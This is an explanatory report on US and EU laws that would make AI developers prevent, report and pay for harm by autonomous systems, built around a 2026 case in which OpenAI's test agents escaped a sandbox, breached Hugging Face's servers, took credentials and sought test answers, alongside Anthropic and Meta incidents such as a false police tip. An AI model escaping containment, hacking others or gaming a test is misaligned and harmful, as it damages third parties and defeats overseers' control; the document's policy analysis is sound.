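# Laws that would make AI developers prevent, report and pay for damage done by their systems

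## What the proposed laws would require, and the incident behind them

Harmful autonomous action is damage that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does through steps no person chose or ordered. Legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed, and in some places passed, laws that require AI developers to guard against such damage, report it, and compensate the people it hurts. The laws apply mainly to frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable models. Debate over the laws intensified in the United States in July 2026, after models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing internally broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face.

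### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where researchers and businesses share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its products from doing such work, to find out the most the models could do. The models worked as agents, with each copy taking a long series of actions towards a goal without a person approving every step. OpenAI meant them to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the open internet, worked out that Hugging Face might be storing answers to the test, and went to get them.

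OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry into Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion within days and stopped it. The company announced it on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had run from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but neither company yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, eight days after the first entry, and its investigators linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and made its part public on 21 July.

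The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Hugging Face found that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials (passwords and access keys) that its services use. It found no tampering with its public models, public datasets or published software. OpenAI added in August that the agents obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, and that some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also entered four accounts on four other online services.

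The damage the two companies have described was small. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access keys. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. According to early reports, the agents used what they took to score higher on the test, but OpenAI later found that the break-in had not improved their scores.

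No person ordered any of this. OpenAI's records of the agents' written reasoning show that one agent noted the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group carried on. People had set up the test, however, and some of them had seen signs of trouble. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing, and testing resumed.

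Other disclosures soon followed. OpenAI reported that its models had entered a few more accounts during other tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. According to The News (2026), Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which are described in Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). One model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

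### Preventing, reporting and paying

A law can act on an event like this at three points in time.

A duty to prevent applies before anyone is hurt. The developer must identify what could go wrong, test for it and put safeguards in place, and a regulator can punish a failure to do so even if no harm follows. In OpenAI's case the duty would have applied to the weeks before 11 July. The companies' own reviews suggest what it might have covered. Anthropic concluded that it would have helped to check every route to the internet before a test and to watch the logs while it ran. OpenAI traced part of the trouble to tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. An employee told Booth anonymously that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system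 on which it ran such tests.

These laws differ mostly in who judges whether the safeguards are good enough. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets developers design their own safeguards. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach as one in which companies choose how to manage risk and disclose the evidence behind their methods, and public bodies check what they say. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around rules that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further by making large developers undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Senate negotiators have discussed a still stronger draft that combines a general duty of care with a government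 power to stop a model's release, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A duty to report begins when a company learns of an event. The company must then send an incident report to a public body, which can warn others, look for patterns across companies and decide whether the rules need changing. The report does not repair the harm to the victim. OpenAI was under no such duty in July 2026 and chose to publish. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, and Booth reports that the state laws cover only events that risk disaster on a very large scale.

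A duty to compensate takes effect last, after someone has been harmed. The injured person sues, and months or years later a court decides whether the developer must pay and how much. The duty can still help prevent accidents, since a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to spend money on avoiding them.

The duties also depend on one another. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation from OpenAI before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Two of the three organisations that Claude had entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so without that disclosure they could not have brought a claim. But the duty to pay can also weaken reporting, because a company that fears being sued may write a less detailed report. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which describes what failed and what the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor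 as to someone trying to prevent the next accident.

### The legal terms

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully harmed them. For example, a shopper who slips on a wet supermarket floor with no warning sign and breaks a wrist can sue the supermarket.

Most such claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a parked car while reading a text message is negligent, but one who hits it after an unforeseeable heart attack usually is not, and the car's owner may get nothing from that driver. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the damage by doing so. Whether an AI developer breached its duty is hard to judge, because a court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and in July 2026 companies had little common practice for containing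 agents of this ability.

Strict liability removes that step, so the defendant pays for the harm however much care it took. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, must pay if it mauls a visitor, even if the cage was the best available. Courts and legislatures have generally reserved this rule for activities that stay dangerous after every sensible precaution. One of the main disputes over new statutes is whether running a frontier model is such an activity.

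Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller pay for harm that a defective product causes. If a toaster with bad wiring sets fire to a kitchen, the company that made it pays for the kitchen. This rule falls somewhere between the other two, because the kitchen's owner has to show that the toaster was defective but not that anyone at the factory was careless. When the complaint is about the design rather than one badly made toaster, many American courts ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

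The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it to use, and a third party is someone who suffers harm without having a contract with either. Suppose a travel agency (the deployer) pays an AI company (the developer) for a model that books rooms, and the model deletes the reservations of a hotel (the third party) that has never dealt with either company. The hotel is in the hardest position because the agency and the AI company could agree in advance who bears which loss, but the hotel never had that chance.

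OpenAI was both developer and deployer, since it was running its own models on its own computers. Hugging Face, which took no part in the test, was in the same position as the hotel. This makes the case simpler than many that courts will see. The Anthropic and Meta incidents are more complicated, because in both an outside testing company called Irregular was running or supplying the test environment, and the models had internet access that the developer did not know about.

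### What every such law has to settle

Anyone drafting one of these laws has to decide whom it covers, which events count, who must be told or paid, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Existing laws and proposals differ considerably on these points.

Coverage usually depends on the size of the model or the developer. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds spare small companies and are easy to check. But what triggers the duties matters as much as which companies they cover. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Neither a law whose duties begin when a model goes on sale nor a power to block releases would have covered it. Booth found no law on the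 security of models that developers use only internally. A law that applied only to developers would also exclude outside testers such as Irregular.

The main choice in deciding which events count is whether to define them by harm or by the system's behaviour. California and New York have set a high threshold of harm. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill introduced on 25 June, uses behaviour instead (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), developers would have to report a model that tries to get round controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down, whether or not anyone is harmed.

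Three federal bodies made a similar distinction in October, when NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. As Hoefer explains it, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place, whether or not outsiders are affected. If an attacker steered the agent, for instance by planting hidden instructions in something it read, the guidance does not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. It has a separate category for near-misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The State Department processed none of the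 visa applications and said its systems were never compromised, so a test based on harm would find almost nothing to report, but Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident.

If behaviour counts as a reportable incident, developers will have to file far more reports. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out of test environments before, and that the company tries to patch each hole as it finds it. The employee is a single anonymous source, but later disclosures from Anthropic and Meta are consistent with this account.

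The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a company to report an incident to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, and the department would have 48 hours to pass the most dangerous cases to Congress. Whether a company meets the deadline depends on what counts as discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, when its alert went off, it easily met a seven-day deadline. If it discovered a reportable event in late May, when one of its teams saw agents on the internet without permission, a report would have been due in early June, a month before Hugging Face was affected. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it also puts no pressure on a company to discover incidents sooner. The model sent the Philadelphia tip in July, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September, and the police heard in early October.

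A report to a government department also does not reach the victim unless the law requires it. According to Merken and Scarcella, every U.S. state already requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. But the company that suffered the breach ordinarily has to give the notice, so if personal data had leaked in July, the duty to write to customers would have fallen first on Hugging Face.

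SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above its revenue threshold. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow fines of up to $2 million. A company knows the maximum for such fines in advance, whereas damages in a lawsuit depend on the harm done. Damages might have been modest for Hugging Face and could be ruinous after a failure at a hospital. Tying the payment to the harm is the appeal of the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.

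### The main measures

Several of these measures are older than the incident. SB 53 dates from 2025, a year after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its sponsors had taken it from a longer draft from early June, the Great American AI Act. That draft contained a preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as lasting three years and aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

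The newest proposal is an outline that two Democrats and a Republican in the House published on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It appears to be the basis of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares that draft with a revised FRONTIER Act. Neither was law on 4 December 2026, and neither would override stronger state laws. For the other federal proposals, this section gives the latest status that the named source reported.

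| Date | Measure | Status | Main effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Law; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Makers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
| October 2024 | EU Product Liability Directive | Law; for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Treats software as a product, with liability for defects | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 |
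| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Law | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, fines | Ziosi; Merken and Scarcella |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Law | Large developers must disclose the gravest incidents | Booth |
| Early June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Draft | Federal rules for frontier models; three-year preemption | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 25 June 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced bill | Report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department within seven days | PYMNTS; InternetUA |
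| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Introduced bill, since revised | Independent audits and transparency reports | Washington Examiner |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' bill | Draft | Duty of care, power to block models, preemption | Stan |
| 7 October 2026 | CLAIM Act | Draft | Easier for third parties to sue developers | Wu; Law360 |
| October 2026 | Guidance from NIST and two security agencies | Voluntary | Defines control incidents and near-misses; channels for reporting them | Hoefer |
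| 19 November 2026 | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | Draft | Broad AI safety bill, apparently the SAFE AI Act | Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs |

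## The case for legal duties to prevent and report harm

Supporters of these duties argue first that developers are best placed to see failures. When a model misbehaves in training or testing, it does so on its developer's computers, and the developer holds the logs. People harmed by a model may not know whose model it was, or even that they were harmed. Governments can see even less, so unless developers report failures, officials may make rules without knowing what has gone wrong.

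Ziosi calls the lawmakers' position an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early law may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. The "trust but verify" approach, first set out in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, is meant to resolve this dilemma. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned that report after vetoing SB 1047, according to CSIS. The reasoning is that companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so a legislature writing detailed safety rules today could easily write bad ones. It can write better ones later, using evidence that companies are required to hand over. This only works if companies report honestly and the evidence is reasonably complete, so supporters want reporting to be compulsory and checked by someone outside the company.

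In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators accepted that the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice before any law required it. But they objected that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail, and said that public authorities need prompt notice of dangers in order to respond. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues from the example of social media, counting as a failure the decade in which Congress left those companies to regulate themselves. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that an escape like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

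The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence that voluntary disclosure comes late. OpenAI went public a day after its investigators connected its agents to the attack, much faster than California's law would have required. Events before July are better evidence. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breakout that went on for months. The public heard about this only after the attack. A company can disclose disasters promptly but withhold the earlier warning signs, which regulators need most to prevent the next disaster.

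### How California's SB 53 works

SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States, and most later American measures borrow from it. Its lighter duties apply once a developer starts to train a model above the computing threshold, but its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold.

Nearly everything in the law depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;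 or evading the control of its developer or user.

The duty to prevent harm requires every large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company must explain how it decides that a model is capable of catastrophic harm, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

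California sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little. Publication gives it a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

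A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The office coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

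The same office receives incident reports. A developer must file one after a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four clauses:

- **Weights:** someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
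- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. The state's form must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to explain the cause, which is odd for a law meant to generate evidence. The office could still ask for an explanation.

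California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Legislators said that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary that names no companies. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, but it also prevents someone harmed by a model from using the state's files to find out who developed it.

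Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer has the same legal duty to report a critical safety incident but faces no fine under the act for failing to do so.

Information can also get out through staff. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for taking certain concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. The concern must involve a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, so an engineer who had seen a string of harmless escapes would have to argue that they pointed to something much worse.

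### Why the July attack fell below the threshold

California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report because, in their view, the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The weights clause can be ruled out because the agents took internal data and credentials from Hugging Face, neither company has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. The agents' conduct was the kind that legislators had in mind for the catastrophe clause, since it was both a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the damage was too small for that clause to apply, because rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials costs far less than $1 billion.

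The wording matters most in the loss-of-control clause, which reads in full, "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." Without the requirement of death or bodily injury, OpenAI would have owed the state a report, because it had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense.

The deception clause is more open to argument because it does not require harm. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive the company, so the exception for tests might not apply. However, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, when they may only have broken out, and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A determined regulator could have tried to make that case, but a company deciding whether to report itself would probably have concluded that it didn't have to.

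These clauses can produce strange results. Suppose a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of business records without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone. The developer would not have to report it, but would have 15 days to do so if the same model had caused one person a minor injury. SB 53 uses broader wording in the part that protects employees, where the weights clause also counts damage to property.

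The threshold limits only the reporting duty. OpenAI still had to publish and follow a framework that covered internal use and models getting around oversight. If its handling of the warnings in May and early July broke its published commitments, the attorney general could seek a fine even though no incident report was due.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho's publication that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

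### The same facts under other laws

Other laws and bills share much of SB 53's vocabulary, but small differences in wording change the outcome. The table shows how each one, had it been in force, would have applied to an attack like the one in July.

| Measure | Deadline for the first report | Does loss of control count without harm? | Would the attack have been reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No | No, according to the state |
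| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not by itself | Doubtful, because the main model was unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Yes | Yes |

New York's law resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's language word for word, as Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the amended law still differs in its 72-hour reporting deadline, its fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and its requirement that large developers keep the state informed about who owns them. But it also finds that the state laws generally require actual harm before an event becomes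 a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference in July, because nothing would have triggered it.

Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, has the same deadline and maximum fine. Its main addition is a compulsory audit by an independent third party. According to CSIS, such a requirement has been hard to pass elsewhere: New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition, and California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. Without an audit, a state that relies on "trust but verify" has few ways to verify what developers tell it.

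The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

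An attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI might have had five days to report it. But a research prototype did most of the damage, and the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The Act may therefore not apply, even though Europe has the better definition for a case like this.

The clearest contrast with California's SB 53 is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced on 23 July. It copies SB 53's four clauses but removes the injury condition from two of them. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights even if it injured no one, and the loss-of-control clause reads only "Loss of control of such model." A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also lists loss of control without conditions. The bill does not define the phrase,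 but it is hard to think of a reading that would exclude agents that escaped a test environment and attacked another company.

The bill's 72-hour deadline would also start differently, running from the moment a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This would make it harder for a company to argue that it hadn't yet "discovered" an incident because nobody had put the facts together. OpenAI's 72 hours could have started in late May, if agents reaching the internet without permission already amounted to a loss of control. Commerce Department officials might not have done anything useful with such an early report, since the bill requires little more detail than California does.

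Failing to report would also cost more. The maximum fine is again $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, and every frontier developer is liable, whatever its size. A company that failed to report an incident for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

### What the federal bills would add

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest beyond the state laws on verification. The July text has two kinds of outside check, which answer different questions.

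The first is a yearly audit of whether a company has followed its own safety framework. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The company could not make payment depend on the result, and would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

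A company can pass an audit like this by faithfully following a poor framework. So the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. It would also assess models that the company uses only internally.

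The drafters have tried to address the worry that inspectors will not be impartial if the company they inspect pays them. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could also lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and singled out its auditing provisions.

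The standard that verifiers must apply is harder to defend. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Nobody can reliably quantify either for a frontier model. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and a developer choosing between them would prefer the one more likely to approve its safeguards.

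Even so, a verifier could have been useful at OpenAI without settling that question. Someone with access to staff and records, whose job included assessing how the company monitors risk, might well have noticed the gap in monitoring that OpenAI's employee described to Booth. Whether they noticed it before the attack would have depended on luck, because the attack came only about six weeks after the warnings in late May, and a verifier might report just twice a year.

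The bills would also give the government some power to act on what it learns. Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) reports that the July version would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Transformer's December comparison of the federal bills, the revised version would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would not set binding federal safety standards.

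Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than a power to block models. Transformer reports that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The senator introduced the bill on 3 December as part of a package, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. If the government can only block a model, officials must find the danger and act on it, possibly while the company is already selling the product. Under an approval rule, the model stays unreleased until the regulator is satisfied, so a slow or poorly informed regulator delays the company instead of missing the danger.

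That is attractive if the main fear is what happens once millions of people can use a model, but it does much less about a model that escapes during testing. Schiff's September essay supports an idea that fits such cases better. It calls for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and for a law requiring every company to accept them.

### Proposals to close the gap

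The simplest way to fix SB 53 would be to delete the five words about death and injury from the loss-of-control clause, as the FRONTIER Act's drafters did. But developers would then file more reports, and the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every one. The additional reports would be of little use if the office couldn't tell serious warnings from trivial ones. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices that California still has to make.

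OpenAI has made a narrower proposal. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin reports that it was the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while they are still being trained or evaluated. It defines a serious incident as conduct "that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

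OpenAI's definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face but fits other recent incidents less well. The model that filed incomplete visa applications and the one that sent a false tip to the police did not have to break through anyone's security, so neither would obviously count. The same goes for the agents that reached the internet in late May, unless "could" covers what they might have done once there. The definition would exclude many trivial reports, but also some of the early warnings that make reporting worthwhile.

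The request for monitoring may be the more valuable part, because the deadlines in SB 53 and the AI Incident Reporting Act start only when the developer discovers an incident. A company can therefore gain from not looking for incidents, and compulsory monitoring would remove that advantage.

Monitoring would also be expensive. OpenAI has said that its new controls required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks OpenAI's request could help it keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, points out that smaller companies may find such costs harder to absorb. That is a reason to consider carefully which developers the duty should cover, but a weaker reason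 to reject monitoring altogether, because an escaped model can do the same damage whatever the size of the company that trained it.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the attack by seeking to add language on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This would add to the duty to prevent harm, whereas the state laws mostly let companies choose their own safeguards.

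California's officials have limited room to fix the threshold themselves. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. In principle, this could bring in a broader federal definition, such as the one for control incidents in October's voluntary guidance. But each developer would have to choose to follow it, and one that preferred to report less could keep using California's definition until the legislature changed it.

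## The case for making developers liable by statute

Several bills in Congress would make the developer pay the victim. Their sponsors want injured people to be compensated, and they also expect the prospect of paying to change how companies behave before any harm occurs. None of the reporting laws would have required anyone to pay Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers, and any fine would have gone to the government.

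The argument is that developers put strangers at risk, know more about that risk than anyone else, and will take enough care only if they bear its cost. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the underlying theory in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applied it to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, who teaches law at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

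### The three premises

The events of July make the first premise easy to accept, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, listed other recent targets, including the Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes the fairness argument that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI.

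The second premise is true in that a developer knows more about its system than anyone else does. It chooses the training, the tests and the safeguards, and it holds the logs. In a model bill written for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that the law should put responsibility on those able to test and safeguard the underlying model. But a developer can still know little about its system. OpenAI's managers, for example, did not understand what their agents were doing in early July. Liability gives a company a reason to find out, though it has little effect on one that sincerely believes the danger is negligible.

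The third premise is too strong as supporters usually put it. OpenAI rebuilt its controls after the attack, at what it called great cost, before any court had ordered it to pay anything. Companies also worry about their reputation, their staff and their regulators. These pressures work best for failures that outsiders hear about and can trace to a company, and OpenAI felt them only after the damage was done. The economic argument needs only the weaker premise that a company that bears only part of the cost of its accidents will spend less on preventing them than the full cost would justify. In September, several senators from both parties said liability would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

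Existing tort law already makes careless companies pay, so the case for Congress to pass a statute also depends on that law being too uncertain or too slow. LawAI, a legal research institute, told Congress that current law will work well in some respects but may leave victims uncompensated or penalise the wrong companies in others. Courts can rule only on the cases that reach them, so they may take years to resolve these problems. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be.

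### The arithmetic of a precaution

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who used it in 1947 to decide a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company should take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in probability × size of loss

Suppose a developer runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of escaping and causing $10 billion in losses. For $40 million a year, it could build better containment that cuts the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce expected losses from $100 million a year to $50 million. The containment would save more than it costs, so a developer that doesn't build it is negligent.

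If courts apply the rule correctly and the developer can pay whatever they award, the developer will build the containment. It costs $40 million, and a developer that has built it owes nothing if an accident still happens, because it was careful. A developer that skips it faces expected damages of 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, whether or not it was careful. It therefore tries to minimize the sum of what it spends on precautions and the damages it still expects to pay. Without the containment, that total is $100 million. With it, the total is $90 million, made up of $40 million for the containment and $50 million in expected damages (0.5% of $10 billion), so the developer builds the containment under this rule too.

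Negligence and strict liability lead the developer to the same decision, which is one of Shavell's results. The incentive to take this precaution is larger under negligence, where it saves the developer $60 million, compared with $10 million under strict liability. The developer bears the remaining expected losses of $50 million a year under strict liability, but under negligence strangers bear them without compensation.

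Strict liability doesn't require perfect safety either. If the containment cost $60 million, the total cost with it would be $110 million, and the developer would save money by going without it and paying for the accidents. A court applying Hand's formula would also find that the precaution wasn't worth its cost.

### Precautions a court can't see, and how much AI to run

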